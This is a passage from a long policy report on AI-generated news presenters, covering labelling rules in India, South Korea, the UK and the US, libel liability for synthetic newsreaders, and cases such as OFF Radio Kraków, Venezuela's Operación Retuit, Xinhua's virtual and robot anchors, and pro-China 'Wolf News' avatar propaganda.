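India's labelling duty is in the IT Rules, which regulate online platforms, so it largely does not cover television. The IT ministry amended the rules on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later, according to Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI generated content* (2026). The changes introduced the term "synthetically generated information", which means audio or visual content that a computer has created or altered so that it appears real, and that shows a person or event in a way people are likely to find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event".

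A fictional presenter easily fits this definition, because she only has to look like a human being. The rule also covers content that appears authentic, so it applies even to an accurate bulletin if the bulletin appears to show a real woman. Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Summary Note* (2026) paraphrases the test as content that seems true "despite the falsehood", which might appear to exempt such a bulletin. The script falls outside the definition, whoever wrote it, because the definition doesn't include text.

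In India, a company that offers a tool for making synthetic content must label the output prominently or, if it is audio, put a spoken disclosure at the start. It must also embed permanent metadata where technically feasible. A social media platform with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check their answers using "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" (MediaNews4U, 2026), and label any content found to be synthetic.

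India's rules apply to "intermediaries", which Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* describes as anyone who receives, stores or sends information on behalf of someone else. This does not cover a television channel that broadcasts its own bulletin. Under these rules, India Today Group could therefore show Sana on Aaj Tak without a label, but it would have to declare that she is AI-generated when it uploaded the same clip to YouTube.

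The ministry's first draft, in October 2025, called for a label covering at least 10 per cent of the picture, or audible during the first 10 per cent of a sound recording. On a high-definition screen, that is a strip 108 lines high across the full width, twice the height of the lettering that China requires. A one-minute audio bulletin would have needed a notice within its first six seconds, but in an hour-long programme the notice could have come nearly six minutes in. The final rules replaced the percentage with a requirement that the label be "prominent". *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) describes this as room for technical and creative differences, but wrongly presents rules that had been in force since February as new proposals.

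In April 2026 the ministry proposed that the label stay clearly visible "throughout the duration of the content", ThePrint reported, so a notice in the opening seconds would no longer be enough. According to Indian Infrastructure's *MeitY proposes stricter disclosure rules for AI generated content* (2026), the proposal would apply to all users of social media and AI tools, but the clause it would amend covers companies that offer the tools. Comments were due by 7 May. In August a minister told parliament that intermediaries must ensure "clear labelling" and traceable metadata, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). The minister did not mention a continuous label, and the proposal had probably not become law by then.

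The rules exempt routine good-faith editing, accessibility improvements and some educational uses. Translation is exempt only if the software doesn't alter a material part of the content. Tamil subtitles would be exempt. Cloning a presenter's voice to deliver a bulletin in Tamil, a language she doesn't speak, is harder to classify because her voice is arguably a material part of the bulletin.

A platform that ignores its duties can lose safe harbour, which normally protects it from liability for what its users post. It must also remove unlawful content within three hours of a valid order, and within two hours of a complaint about impersonation. The two-hour deadline helps human newsreaders whose faces appear in fake bulletins.

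Television falls under a different ministry and an older law. *MIB cautions TV channels on AI use* (Sultan, 2026) reports that on 21 October the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting advised private satellite channels that they might limit AI to an "assistive capacity" and should not let it compromise the accuracy, authenticity or sensitivity of news. It is hard to tell whether a synthetic presenter counts as assistive. One that reads a journalist's script helps the newsroom as an autocue does, but it also replaces the most visible person there. The advisory does not seem to require a label in either case.

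News sites and streaming services received a similar advisory less than two weeks later. It lists nine areas where publishers should take more care, including AI-generated content, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026).

India regularly punishes broadcasters for breaking its broadcasting rules, but it has no AI labelling rule to enforce. The advisory is not law, though the Programme Code behind it is. The code bans defamation and deliberate falsehood, among other things, but has no rule on AI. According to the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *Private TV Channels*, the ministry's monitoring centre can record around 900 channels and currently watches all those with permission to broadcast. A written answer to the upper house of parliament lists 94 cases from 2022 to 2025 in which the government acted on breaches of the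 programme and advertising codes, with measures ranging from warnings to orders to go off air (Rajya Sabha, 2025).

### South Korea

South Korean broadcasters were early users of synthetic presenters, and the country's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, seems at first to cover them. Under Article 31, a business that uses AI to provide sound, images or video that people would struggle to tell from reality must clearly inform users that the content is AI-generated. Works of art may carry the notice in a form that doesn't spoil them.

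The Act's labelling duty applies to companies that develop AI or offer AI products and services, but not to "users", who receive those products. Guidance from the science ministry treats a producer who makes a film with generative AI as a user. A broadcaster that rents an avatar and puts it in its own bulletin is in much the same position. If it also counts as a user, DeepBrain AI would have duties when it supplies a replica like Kim Ju-ha's, while MBN would have none to its viewers.

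One counterargument is that the Act aims to make AI trustworthy for the public, and a newscast's viewers need the information more than the newsroom that ordered the avatar. A broadcaster that let viewers question a synthetic newsreader would also be offering them an AI service, so it would be much harder to describe as a mere user. But for an ordinary bulletin, the film comparison seems decisive. The result is almost the reverse of the EU's division of labour, in which the supplier adds the hidden mark and the broadcaster tells the audience.

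The maximum administrative fine under the Act is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines, so broadcasters are unlikely to face one before late January 2027.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no labelling rule for synthetic presenters. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Broadcasting Code for television and radio, explained in an April 2023 note to broadcasters that the Code applies to synthetic media as it does to all other content. A broadcaster may use a synthetic presenter but remains responsible for the result.

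Two Ofcom rules matter most. News must be duly accurate and duly impartial, and our checked script is both. Factual programmes must also not "materially mislead the audience", though Ofcom's guidance applies this only to misleading content that could cause harm or offence. Mistaking a synthetic presenter for a real woman does a viewer little obvious harm if everything the presenter reads about the bridge is true, so an unlabelled presenter would probably comply.

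An October 2025 case shows how the result could change. Ofcom found that the BBC had seriously breached the rule on misleading audiences because it had not told viewers that the 13-year-old narrator of its documentary about Gaza was the son of an official in the Hamas-run government. Ofcom objected mainly that viewers lacked a fact they needed to judge what he said.

A broadcaster could fairly reply that the boy's father was relevant to the film's impartiality, while using a synthetic newsreader doesn't affect whether the bridge is closed. That argument works for a studio bulletin, but less well for a synthetic reporter who appears to stand at the scene, as in Channel 4's film.

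Ofcom can order a broadcaster to air a correction or a statement of its findings. It can also fine commercial licence holders up to £250,000 or 5 per cent of their qualifying revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases revoke a licence. The Code doesn't cover a newspaper's videos or a stream like Mirage's on X. It generally bars politicians from reading the news but has no equivalent restriction on software.

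The British approach spares Ofcom from defining a deep fake or deciding how many seconds a caption should last. But broadcasters have to guess what disclosure is enough, and viewers find out that a presenter is synthetic only after a complaint, which they are unlikely to make if they believe the presenter is real.

### The United States

No general federal law requires an American broadcaster to label a synthetic newsreader. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, ruled in February 2024 that restrictions on robocalls apply to AI-generated voices. Later that year it proposed that stations disclose AI-generated content in political advertisements. Even if the FCC had adopted that proposal, it would not have applied to newsreaders.

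An older FCC rule comes closer, requiring stations to announce that material is recorded if they try to give the impression that it is happening live. A synthetic bulletin presented as live could break that rule, but the required notice would tell viewers only that the bulletin was recorded, not that its presenter was synthetic.

Free speech is the main reason for the gap. The First Amendment strongly protects editorial decisions, and a law that forces a newsroom to add words to its broadcast invites a legal challenge. Supporters of labels can argue that a short, factual notice doesn't interfere with anyone's opinions. American courts have mostly accepted that argument for advertising, where the Constitution gives speakers less protection, but it is much harder to make for news.

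New York has a law for advertisements but only a bill for news. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the advertising law on 11 December 2025, effective June 2026. Anyone who produces an advertisement must conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" they know it contains. The penalty is $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law defines the performer as a digital figure that seems human but that viewers wouldn't recognise as any identifiable person, so it covers fictional presenters but not replicas of real people, which fall under the laws on likeness. Audio advertisements are exempt.

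Our presenter could therefore report the council vote in New York without a label, but she would need one in a car advertisement. If the station used her to promote its own newscast, an exception for advertisements for television programmes would probably apply, provided that she appears in the newscast in the same way.

The New York FAIR News Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would require news content substantially created by generative AI to carry a disclaimer and be reviewed before publication by a person with editorial control. Employers would also have to tell newsroom staff how they use AI. The bill focuses on how content is composed, so it is unclear how it would apply to a synthetic presenter reading a human-written script, where AI arguably created most of the video but none of the news. If the bill does not become law before the two-year legislative session ends this month,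 its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to the makers of AI systems. The legislature postponed its start from January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's labelling duty. A company whose generative system has more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio it generates, and must offer a free tool to detect that disclosure. It must also give users the option of a visible label, which a broadcaster, as the user, could decline. Smaller suppliers of avatars are exempt. Violations cost $5,000 each, and the state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can bring cases. From January 2027, large platforms will have to show users the provenance data they find, which should make the hidden disclosure more useful to viewers.

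On the day Hochul signed New York's law, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. In it, he told the FCC's chairman to begin considering a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The standard would cover AI models, so it could weaken the duties California places on suppliers without creating any for broadcasters.

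### The same presenter in each place

The table applies each rule to the fictional presenter with the checked script. The EU is included for comparison.

| Place | Does the bulletin need a label? | Who has to add it | Form | Who enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, as the Commission reads the law | The broadcaster; the supplier adds a hidden mark | Clear at each viewer's first exposure | National authorities |
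| China | Yes online; unclear on ordinary television | Supplier, uploader and platform | Visible or audible label, plus a hidden mark | Internet, industry, police and broadcasting regulators |
| India | Not on television; yes on large platforms | The AI tool's supplier and the platform | "Prominent" label or spoken notice at the start, plus metadata where feasible | IT ministry; platforms risk their safe harbour |
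| South Korea | Probably not from the broadcaster | The company offering the AI service | A notice that users can clearly recognise | Science ministry, with no fines yet |
| United Kingdom | Only if leaving it out would materially mislead | The broadcaster | Not specified | Ofcom |
| US, federal | No | Nobody | None | No labelling rule to enforce |
| New York | Only in an advertisement | The advertisement's producer | Conspicuous disclosure | State authorities |
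| California | Hidden mark only | Makers of AI systems with over a million monthly users | Metadata; visible label optional | Attorney general and local government lawyers |

A broadcaster that wanted a single version for every market could put a permanent caption on the picture, announce at the start that the presenter is synthetic, and leave the supplier's metadata in the file. This would cost almost nothing, though the label itself may reduce viewers' trust. No regulator in these five countries appears to have penalised a broadcaster for an unlabelled synthetic newsreader, so nobody knows how strictly they would interpret their rules.

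### When the government also runs the news

China has the most complete labelling system of the five countries, and it benefits viewers. If someone posts a video of a fake newsreader selling a miracle cure, the platform may label it even if the poster doesn't, and the hidden mark can help investigators find its source. Viewers in Beijing who see the label learn, as viewers in Berlin do, that the presenter's face is AI-generated.

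An AI label doesn't tell viewers in the EU or China who chose the stories. This matters less in the EU, because viewers who doubt one outlet can turn to another with different owners. In China, online news services need a government permit, and private investors may not take part in gathering or editing news. A correctly labelled synthetic presenter can still read a script that omits whatever officials wanted left out. China's rule against fake news doesn't prevent such omissions, because the state decides what is fake.

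Enforcement is also difficult because the authorities that would punish a missing label belong to the same state as Xinhua and the national broadcaster. They lose nothing by fining a private account, but a public finding against Xinhua would embarrass the government. A tracing mark that identifies a fraudster's supplier may also lead officials to somebody who used an avatar to criticise them anonymously.

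State ownership alone doesn't cause these problems. The British public funds the BBC, yet Ofcom found against it over the Gaza film and could do the same over a presenter. India lies somewhere in between. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting sent its October advisory to private satellite channels, but it also oversees the public broadcaster, whose farming channel, DD Kisan, has used AI presenters since 2024. In May the ministry published a notification about sending platforms notices of unlawful information (Ministry of Information and Broadcasting, 2026), so it also has some influence over what appears online. But Indian channels can take the ministry to court, and private newspapers report on its advisories.

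Labels may even help a state broadcaster in a way they don't help an independent one. If viewers learn that artificial presenters carry a notice, they may treat a human newsreader without one as more reliable, although both read from the same approved script. Nobody has tested this, and the experiments on labels took place mostly in countries with a competitive press. To judge whether viewers are protected, it is more useful to ask whether someone who spots an unlabelled presenter on the government's own channel can complain to a body that is free to rule against it, and whether another outlet can report the ruling.

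## Who answers for what a synthetic presenter says

Labelling an avatar tells viewers what is reading the news, but it does not settle who must put things right if the avatar falsely accuses someone of a crime. Legally, that is the broadcaster's responsibility, just as it would be if a human had read the same words. A human presenter adds a kind of accountability that is mostly outside the law, because she puts her own name and face to the script and may refuse to read it.

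### A false accusation in the fire story

Suppose a house burns down and the police interview the landlord as a witness. A journalist asks a language model to turn the news agency's report into a 40-word script, and the model produces a draft in which the landlord is under arrest. An editor in a hurry approves it. The supplier's software generates the presenter's voice and face, and the broadcaster airs the bulletin.

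In England the landlord could sue the broadcaster for libel. He could also sue the journalist and the editor, although their employer would normally pay. The fact that a machine wrote the sentence would not be a defence, because they chose to publish it. English law protects some mistaken reports on matters of public interest, but only if the publisher reasonably believed that publishing them served that interest. An editor who never compared the draft with the agency's report would struggle to show this.

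The supplier is in a better position than the broadcaster. The Defamation Act 1996 gives a defence to companies that merely provide the equipment or service through which others distribute a statement, if they took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect a libel. A company that turned an approved script into video could probably use this defence. The broadcaster might still try to recover its losses from the supplier, for example if the speech model dropped the word "not" from "police have not arrested the landlord". The outcome would depend on the contract, and suppliers have a strong incentive to make customers responsible for what they publish.

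| Where the error enters | Who answers to the landlord | What a human newsreader might have done |
|---|---|---|
| The language model invents the arrest and the editor misses it | Broadcaster, journalist and editor | Noticed that it contradicts the earlier bulletin |
| The agency's report was wrong | Broadcaster and agency | Probably nothing |
| The speech model drops "not" | Broadcaster | Corrected herself in the next sentence |
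| An interactive presenter invents the arrest in reply to a viewer | Broadcaster, perhaps the supplier too | Declined to guess |

The interactive presenter is the hardest case, especially in the United States, where a person it falsely accuses must prove fault. A landlord, as a private person, would have to show at least carelessness, and could argue that the broadcaster was careless to launch such a presenter without strict limits. A mayor would have to show that the broadcaster knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. The mayor might have no remedy, because software has no beliefs for a court to examine and nobody at the broadcaster saw the sentence before viewers heard it.

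A chatbot case suggests how courts might decide who is responsible for a synthetic presenter's false statements. ChatGPT had falsely linked Mark Walters, an American radio host, to embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him in his defamation suit against OpenAI, partly because he had not shown that the company was negligent or had knowingly or recklessly published a falsehood.

English law gives broadcasters a defence when someone they cannot effectively control, such as a caller to a phone-in, defames somebody during a live programme. That defence seems a poor fit for an avatar, which the broadcaster chose, configured and could have switched off.

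Broadcasting regulators also place responsibility on the licence holder or its editor. According to KRRiT, Poland's National Broadcasting Council, its member Marzena Paczuska told a conference that the editor-in-chief is responsible for published content, whether an algorithm or a person created it.

All this is a prediction from general rules. No established outlet seems to have reported a judgment or a regulator's ruling over a false statement delivered by a synthetic newsreader. Mirage's two factual errors, which it corrected itself, are among the few documented mistakes by synthetic presenters. Perhaps broadcasters have mostly given these presenters short, safe scripts, or anyone wronged never complained.

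### How much a human newsreader can really do

Many newsreaders read what a producer hands them, so it is unfair to compare an avatar with Walter Cronkite, who was managing editor of his own programme. Under the Defamation Act 1996, employees share their employer's position only to the extent that they are responsible for the content or the decision to publish it. A newsreader with no say in the script may therefore be almost as safe from a libel claim as an avatar.

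A human anchor's reputation is more at risk. In 2015 NBC suspended Brian Williams, the anchor of Nightly News, for six months without pay because he had told a false story about coming under fire in a helicopter in Iraq, and he never returned to the programme. But he was punished for his own words, and an anchor who reads out a producer's mistake rarely suffers anything similar.

Human presenters can also refuse to take part. Liz Wahl resigned on air in 2014 from RT America, the American arm of a Russian state channel, over its coverage of Ukraine. When Xinhua introduced its replicas, The Irish Times' *Sometimes television news is just too human* pointed out that virtual anchors are less likely to depart from the script, which is one of their advantages for the Chinese authorities.

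Wahl was an exception, though. In March 2018 anchors at dozens of Sinclair Broadcast Group stations in the United States read out nearly identical warnings about false news, which head office had written. Some disliked doing it, but their contracts made leaving expensive. A producer in Nebraska resigned over it. Avatars would have read the same script with the same immediate result, but Sinclair's employees could tell reporters what the company had asked of them. The story spread because people saw familiar local anchors reciting the same sentences.

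Even a newsreader with no say over the news is one more person who reads the script before the public hears it. She may remember, for example, that a landlord the script calls a suspect was only a witness at noon. I think this check is the most ordinary part of human accountability and the part broadcasters are most likely to lose without noticing.

Researchers, including Ali and Ferrucci (2025) in *‘Zero Human Emotion’*, have begun to study how journalism's norms change when AI anchors replace human presenters. Their title names one thing they think is missing. Muhammad Ali, who comes from Pakistan, where such anchors have been on air for years, addressed responsibility more directly in a University of Colorado Boulder profile. He said a station can require a journalist to hand over his face, but "that face doesn't come with his integrity and objectivity and beliefs". Pakistani stations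 now employ "prompt managers", who use AI to create and refine what the anchors read. They have much of the influence over the words that a senior presenter would have, but viewers do not know their names.

Future journalists seem to share the worry. Wen, Ahadzadeh and Lee (2026) interviewed 15 Chinese journalism students, who regarded robot journalists as incompetent moral agents. The views of 15 students can't settle what a machine is responsible for, but they are relevant because these students would have to work with robot journalists.

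### OFF Radio Kraków

Radio Kraków, a public broadcaster in Poland's second-largest city, transmits its OFF channel online and on digital radio. For nine years OFF played mostly automated music, with a two-hour live slot and weekly shows by outside contributors, according to the station's statement, *Oświadczenie Redaktora Naczelnego Radia Kraków*. The station ended the contributors' contracts in late August 2024. About a dozen journalists lost their work, according to the Associated Press article *Polish radio station replaces journalists with AI 'presenters'*.

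On 22 October the channel relaunched with three AI presenters, each with an invented personality and an AI-generated portrait. The station meant them to be "model representatives of Generation Z", according to Notes from Poland's *Polish broadcaster shuts down AI-run radio station after a week following backlash* (2024). That afternoon one of them "interviewed" Wisława Szymborska, a Nobel Prize-winning poet who died in 2012. A synthetic version of her voice commented on the 2024 Nobel laureates, according to Polskie Radio's *Interview with a Polish Nobel laureate raises controversy* (2024).

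Marcin Pulit, the editor-in-chief, explained the production process in Radio Kraków's *Redaktor naczelny Radia Kraków nie zamierzam nikogo zastępować sztuczną inteligencją*. A journalist fed data into the AI tools and checked the output before software turned the text into speech. For the Szymborska programme, the station wrote the questions and AI suggested how she would have answered. The foundation that looks after her legacy had given permission.

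Mateusz Demski, one of the dismissed presenters, had interviewed Ukrainians who fled the war during his time at the station. He published an open letter on the day of the launch, and more than 15,000 people had signed his petition by the next morning. Another former host, Zaleski, had accepted losing his programme until he heard the interview with Szymborska. Firstpost's *Poland radio station fires host to hire AI presenter* reports his remark that he had attended her funeral and was therefore certain she was dead. The digital affairs minister called for legislation.

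Pulit replied that nobody had lost a job because of AI, since the station had let the contributors go when its audience was "close to zero". Firstpost reports that the audience then jumped to 8,000, but a national scandal would have attracted listeners to almost any channel. After the experiment, OFF broadcast only music, without presenters, and heise online's *Polish AI program for radio discontinued after just one week* takes this as support for the theory that the station wanted to save money. But the station had by then lost both its human and its AI presenters, which would also explain the change.

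Radio Kraków ended the experiment on 28 October, less than a week into a planned three months and before an "interview" with the statesman Józef Piłsudski scheduled for Independence Day. Pulit called the project a success because it had started a debate, and maintained that the station had always marked AI content clearly. In a post that Notes from Poland reproduced, a listener complained that the Szymborska programme carried no notice that the words weren't hers. Both could be right if the notice was on the website and the listener only heard the broadcast.

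The station had most of what people ask for when they want accountable AI. Pulit was a named editor, a journalist checked the output, and the law was clear about who was responsible. When a member of parliament asked about the affair, Poland's Ministry of Culture and National Heritage replied that it had not sought an explanation from the station, because under the Broadcasting Act a broadcaster shapes its own programmes and is responsible for them. Pulit did quickly answer to the public.

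But nobody had to go into a studio and pretend to interview a dead woman. A human host might have refused, or at least asked whether listeners would be offended. The station also had an invented presenter, Alex Szulc, whom it described as nonbinary. The New York Times reported that LGBTQ activists objected that they needed a real person to speak for them, and the station rewrote the biography. A real nonbinary presenter could have raised that objection before the launch.

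Szymborska was dead and could not object to the programme. Lawyers quoted by Polskie Radio thought it might have infringed her personal rights. The ethicist Sven Nyholm, in MCML's *Artificial Intelligence as a Radio Host* (2024), stressed context, transparency and consent, and noted that her foundation had consented. That permission may well have resolved the legal problem, but it was not evidence of what she would have thought of the laureates.

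### Operación Retuit

Two months earlier, independent journalists in Venezuela had used synthetic presenters because showing a human one was dangerous. After the disputed presidential election of July 2024, Nicolás Maduro's government arrested protesters and reporters. By 19 August the authorities had detained nine journalists and charged four with terrorism, according to Global Voices' *Venezuelans use AI avatars and Instagram Live to fight back Maduro's repression* (2024).

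On 13 August more than a dozen outlets launched Operación Retuit ("Operation Retweet"), a series of short social media videos that compiled their verified reporting. The name mocks Operación Tun Tun ("Operation Knock Knock"), the Venezuelan government's name for its crackdown. Two avatars read the news, El Pana (slang for "friend") and La Chama ("the girl"). Reuters' *Venezuela's newest news agency says AI anchors protect reporters amid government crackdown* (2024) reports that Carlos Huertas, director of Connectas, the Colombian organisation that led the project, said they had decided to make AI the "face" of the information. The Week's *How AI is offering journalists protection from persecution in Venezuela* quotes him telling The Guardian that being on camera was "no longer so sensible".

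The avatars' script stated that the presenters were not real but that journalists had made and verified the content, according to GZERO Media's *Meet Venezuela's new AI broadcasters*. This is close to the ideal label for a presenter because it distinguishes the synthetic presenter from the human reporting.

In this case, a human presenter would have added very little accountability that anyone should want, because the people most eager to hold the presenter to account were the police. Latin America Reports' *Operation Retweet* describes how several outlets had already removed reporters' names from articles to protect them from the police. The avatars therefore took away nothing that readers still had. Viewers could still judge the project by the outlets behind it and by Huertas, who gave interviews under his own name.

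If a pooled bulletin contained an error, a viewer might not know which of the dozen outlets had made it. A forger could also copy El Pana, and although Connectas could disown the fake, there was no real El Pana to do so on camera. Venezuelans had reason to be suspicious, because government-sponsored campaigns had used AI anchors to spread false news the year before, as Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuelan Journalists Use AI to Report Quality News Without Getting Caught* (2024) noted. Operación Retuit differed from those campaigns in that known newsrooms vouched for it.

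### Who controls a presenter's face and voice

A replica presenter also attaches a real person's reputation to words she may never have seen. According to the University of Colorado Boulder profile, some stations have required anchors to sign over the rights to their faces so that digital versions of them can work without holidays, sick pay or health insurance.

New York and California have limited such contracts since January 2025. In both states, a clause that allows a digital replica is unenforceable if three conditions are all met: the replica would do work the person would otherwise have done herself, the contract doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and neither a lawyer nor a suitable union agreement protected her. An anchor who signed a one-line clause without advice could therefore challenge it, but probably not if her lawyer had read it, even if she was paid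 very little.

Unions can bargain for more protection. The 2023 film and television agreement of SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, requires consent and pay for digital replicas of actors. The union also represents many broadcasters, but under separate contracts, so an anchor may not have the same protection. News unions have had some success enforcing AI clauses. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that the American political news outlet Politico had broken its union contract by introducing AI products without the notice and human oversight the contract required.

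Agreeing to have one's voice copied is different from agreeing to what the copy reads. When the Swiss broadcaster aired clones of its radio hosts in 2023, AI also wrote the scripts, according to the Reuters Institute. That experiment lasted one day, with the hosts' colleagues around. A fair contract for a permanent replica, such as MBN's copy of Kim Ju-ha, would need to cover which programmes and languages the copy may appear in, whether she can veto a script, what she earns when it is used in her place, and what happens to it when she leaves.

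Many presenters are imitated without ever being offered a contract. In 2023 fraudsters used fake footage of the BBC presenters Matthew Amroliwala and Sally Bundock to promote an investment scam. The same year, a manipulated video showed the CBS presenter Gayle King advertising a weight-loss product, and she had to tell her followers that she had nothing to do with it. These presenters could warn their audiences but could do little about the makers, who were anonymous.

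The law is clearer when a known company uses the copy to sell something. An American appeals court ruled in 1988 that Ford's advertising agency had wronged the singer Bette Midler by hiring someone to imitate her voice. Four years later the same court let Vanna White, hostess of the game show *Wheel of Fortune*, sue Samsung over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig and evening gown beside a game board. White's case is relevant to broadcasters with "fictional" presenters because the court let her sue even though nobody could have mistaken the robot for her.

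The law protects news more than advertising, but not without limit. In 1977 the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect a Scripps station that broadcast a human cannonball's entire act without his consent. A rival channel that used a synthetic copy of a famous anchor to read its bulletins would similarly be taking the performance she is paid for. English law gives people no general right in their face or voice, so a presenter there would have to rely on data protection law or show that the channel had falsely implied her endorsement.

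Proving that a voice is a copy can be difficult too. David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, sued Google in January 2026, alleging that the male voice in NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations, imitates his. Google says it hired a professional actor.

### Whether a named editor is enough

Critics say that synthetic presenters dilute responsibility, because the journalist can blame the model, the supplier can blame the customer, and the avatar can't be blamed. A broadcaster can respond by naming the editor in charge and publishing a corrections policy. This works well for the bridge bulletin, because one person can read its 150 words, compare them with the sources and stop the bulletin if they are wrong.

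Six newsroom staff interviewed for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) assigned responsibility for AI errors to a human author or editor, though mostly in response to hypothetical cases. One of them held management responsible, arguing that no organisation could hire 15,000 people to check everything its AI wrote, but made an exception for employees who used AI negligently or skipped the approval procedure.

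That exception could apply so often that the rule has little effect. If management sets a pace too fast for anyone to follow the procedure, every error counts as an employee's negligence. The study compares this to a "moral crumple zone". Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term for cases where a front-line worker takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

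A named editor stops being a real safeguard when there is too much output to check. The Daily News Now! publishes about 11,000 AI-generated podcast episodes a day. Checking each one for just three minutes would take 550 hours, or about 69 people working eight-hour shifts. A single named editor could be blamed for the episodes without knowing what the network had published. An interactive presenter has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its editor can read the answers only afterwards.

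A corrections policy also has to meet the Australian regulator's objection to corrections that appear only on a website. If the avatar falsely reports the landlord's arrest in the six o'clock bulletin, the correction belongs in the same bulletin the next day. For a serious error, the editor could read it in person, which would take a minute of airtime and show viewers who was responsible.

Neither measure replaces a colleague who can say no. Pulit was a named editor, but he had no presenter left to argue with. A broadcaster could partly make up for this by giving journalists who write for an avatar the right to refuse a script, and by letting presenters withdraw their replicas from stories they object to. The claim that synthetic presenters dilute responsibility is therefore strongest for a station that replaces an experienced anchor, automates the scripts and keeps one overworked editor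 to sign them off. It is weak for a small newsroom that has never had an anchor and checks every word.

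## State media, propaganda and covert influence campaigns

A government that controls a newsroom may prefer synthetic presenters because a human newsreader can refuse to read a script. Chinese state media have openly used them since 2018, and covert influence campaigns began using them to imitate news programmes in late 2022. The technology has made fake news clips much easier to produce, especially clips that copy a real newsroom's name and voices. There is far less evidence that it has made propaganda more persuasive.

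### Xinhua's replicas and robots

Xinhua showed its first AI anchors at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2018 (Arab News, *Chinese state media debuts 'AI' news anchors*, 2018). The search company Sogou had built replicas of two of the agency's presenters, Zhang Zhao for English and Qiu Hao for Chinese. In the first English script, Xinhua had Zhang's replica introduce itself as an artificial intelligence anchor and explain that "texts will be typed into my system uninterrupted".

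Xinhua's reasons for using AI anchors sounded much like those of a commercial broadcaster. According to Canavilhas and colleagues, the agency expected lower production costs, more efficient daily coverage and a presenter who would not tire during breaking news. *This Chinese news agency has two new AI anchors* (Qian, 2018) quotes a Sogou representative who said the anchors would assist human reporters, not replace them.

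In 2019 Xinhua added Xin Xiaomeng, a synthetic replica of its anchor Qu Meng. South China Morning Post's *China's Xinhua presents news using robot news anchor* describes a one-minute video in which the replica reported on delegates arriving in Beijing for the annual parliament meeting. The World Economic Forum (2019) reported that an improved male anchor, Xin Xiaohao, could stand up and gesture.

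The newspaper called Xin Xiaomeng a robot, although she existed only on screen. Xinhua has since introduced physical robot presenters, Xinyan and Xinyu, which it unveiled on 5 November 2026 at the World Media Summit in Beijing, an event it organises with the city government. Xinhua (2026) called them the world's first "bionic humanoid robot news anchors". They are human-sized and have artificial skin. The Chinese robot maker UBTECH developed them with the agency, and the film director Zhang Yimou designed their look, according to a press release published by Les News Eco, *Présentation des premiers robots humanoïdes bioniques présentateurs de journal télévisé au monde* (2026). Qian Tong, who runs Xinhua's new media centre, said they would help journalists present news, deliver it in several languages and interact with people on location.

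The source of the robots' words will probably matter more than their bodies. Xinhua says the robots can retrieve authoritative news and political information in real time from reliable sources, which should reduce the risk that the AI makes things up. But Xinhua presumably decides which sources are reliable, so it can also exclude facts it doesn't want reported. An answer about a protest could contain no AI errors and still omit the protest's cause. Xinhua and UBTECH also plan to use the technology in schools, public spaces and cultural exchanges abroad. It isn't clear whether the robots will read a regular bulletin, and like many synthetic presenters before them, they may be little used after their launch.

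### A presenter with preset answers

People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, introduced its synthetic presenter Ren Xiaorong in 2023. She was available around the clock, and users could pick from a list of questions, but not ask their own, about the "Two Sessions", the annual meetings of China's parliament and its main political advisory body. Canavilhas and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that each question led to a generic answer in line with party policy.

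Ren Xiaorong appeared interactive, but an editor could approve every answer in advance, as with recorded bulletins. Synthesia limited its copy of the TechCrunch reporter to one article but let people ask it anything, which carried the same risk of awkward questions that a human anchor faces when taking calls from the public. People's Daily avoided that risk by not allowing open conversation.

### What the audience is told

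Xinhua and People's Daily openly use synthetic presenters and advertise them at launch. But in July 2025 researchers at Hong Kong Baptist University wrote that Xinhua does not always label its AI anchors clearly, which makes them very hard to tell from the agency's human presenters. Chinese rules had required labels on deepfakes since January 2023, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *AI deepfake news anchors found in pro-China footage on social media* (2023).

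Neither Xinhua's notice nor the press release mentions a label for the robots. The robots are an awkward case for any labelling rule, because footage of them shows a real object and only the voice is computer-generated.

### Invented news channels

In late 2022 Graphika, a company that maps online networks, found two videos from "Wolf News", a probably fictitious channel. Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese influence operation, was promoting them on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. One video accused the US government of hypocrisy over gun violence, and the other stressed the importance of US-Chinese cooperation to the world economy.

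Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* reports that the researchers first took the two newsreaders for paid actors. Reverse image searches then turned up the same man and woman in marketing videos in several languages, including an advertisement for freight brokers in which the man introduces himself as an avatar. They were "Jason" and "Anna" from Synthesia's catalogue. Synthesia said on its website that it screened all content and did not tolerate political material, but the videos got through.

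Neither video had more than 300 views, and the English scripts were full of grammatical mistakes. Within weeks, other people had used the same tools to make videos aimed at Burkina Faso, where the military had seized power. Synthesia confirmed that its technology had produced pro-military propaganda, according to The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media*.

"House of News" appeared on YouTube around the same time. Its English-speaking avatars, also from Synthesia, told viewers that reports of Venezuela's economic collapse were exaggerated. Venezuelan state television showed clips from the channel, so an invented foreign outlet could seem to confirm what the government was telling Venezuelans. A government can also pay a real foreign presenter to do this, but the presenter might later admit to it.

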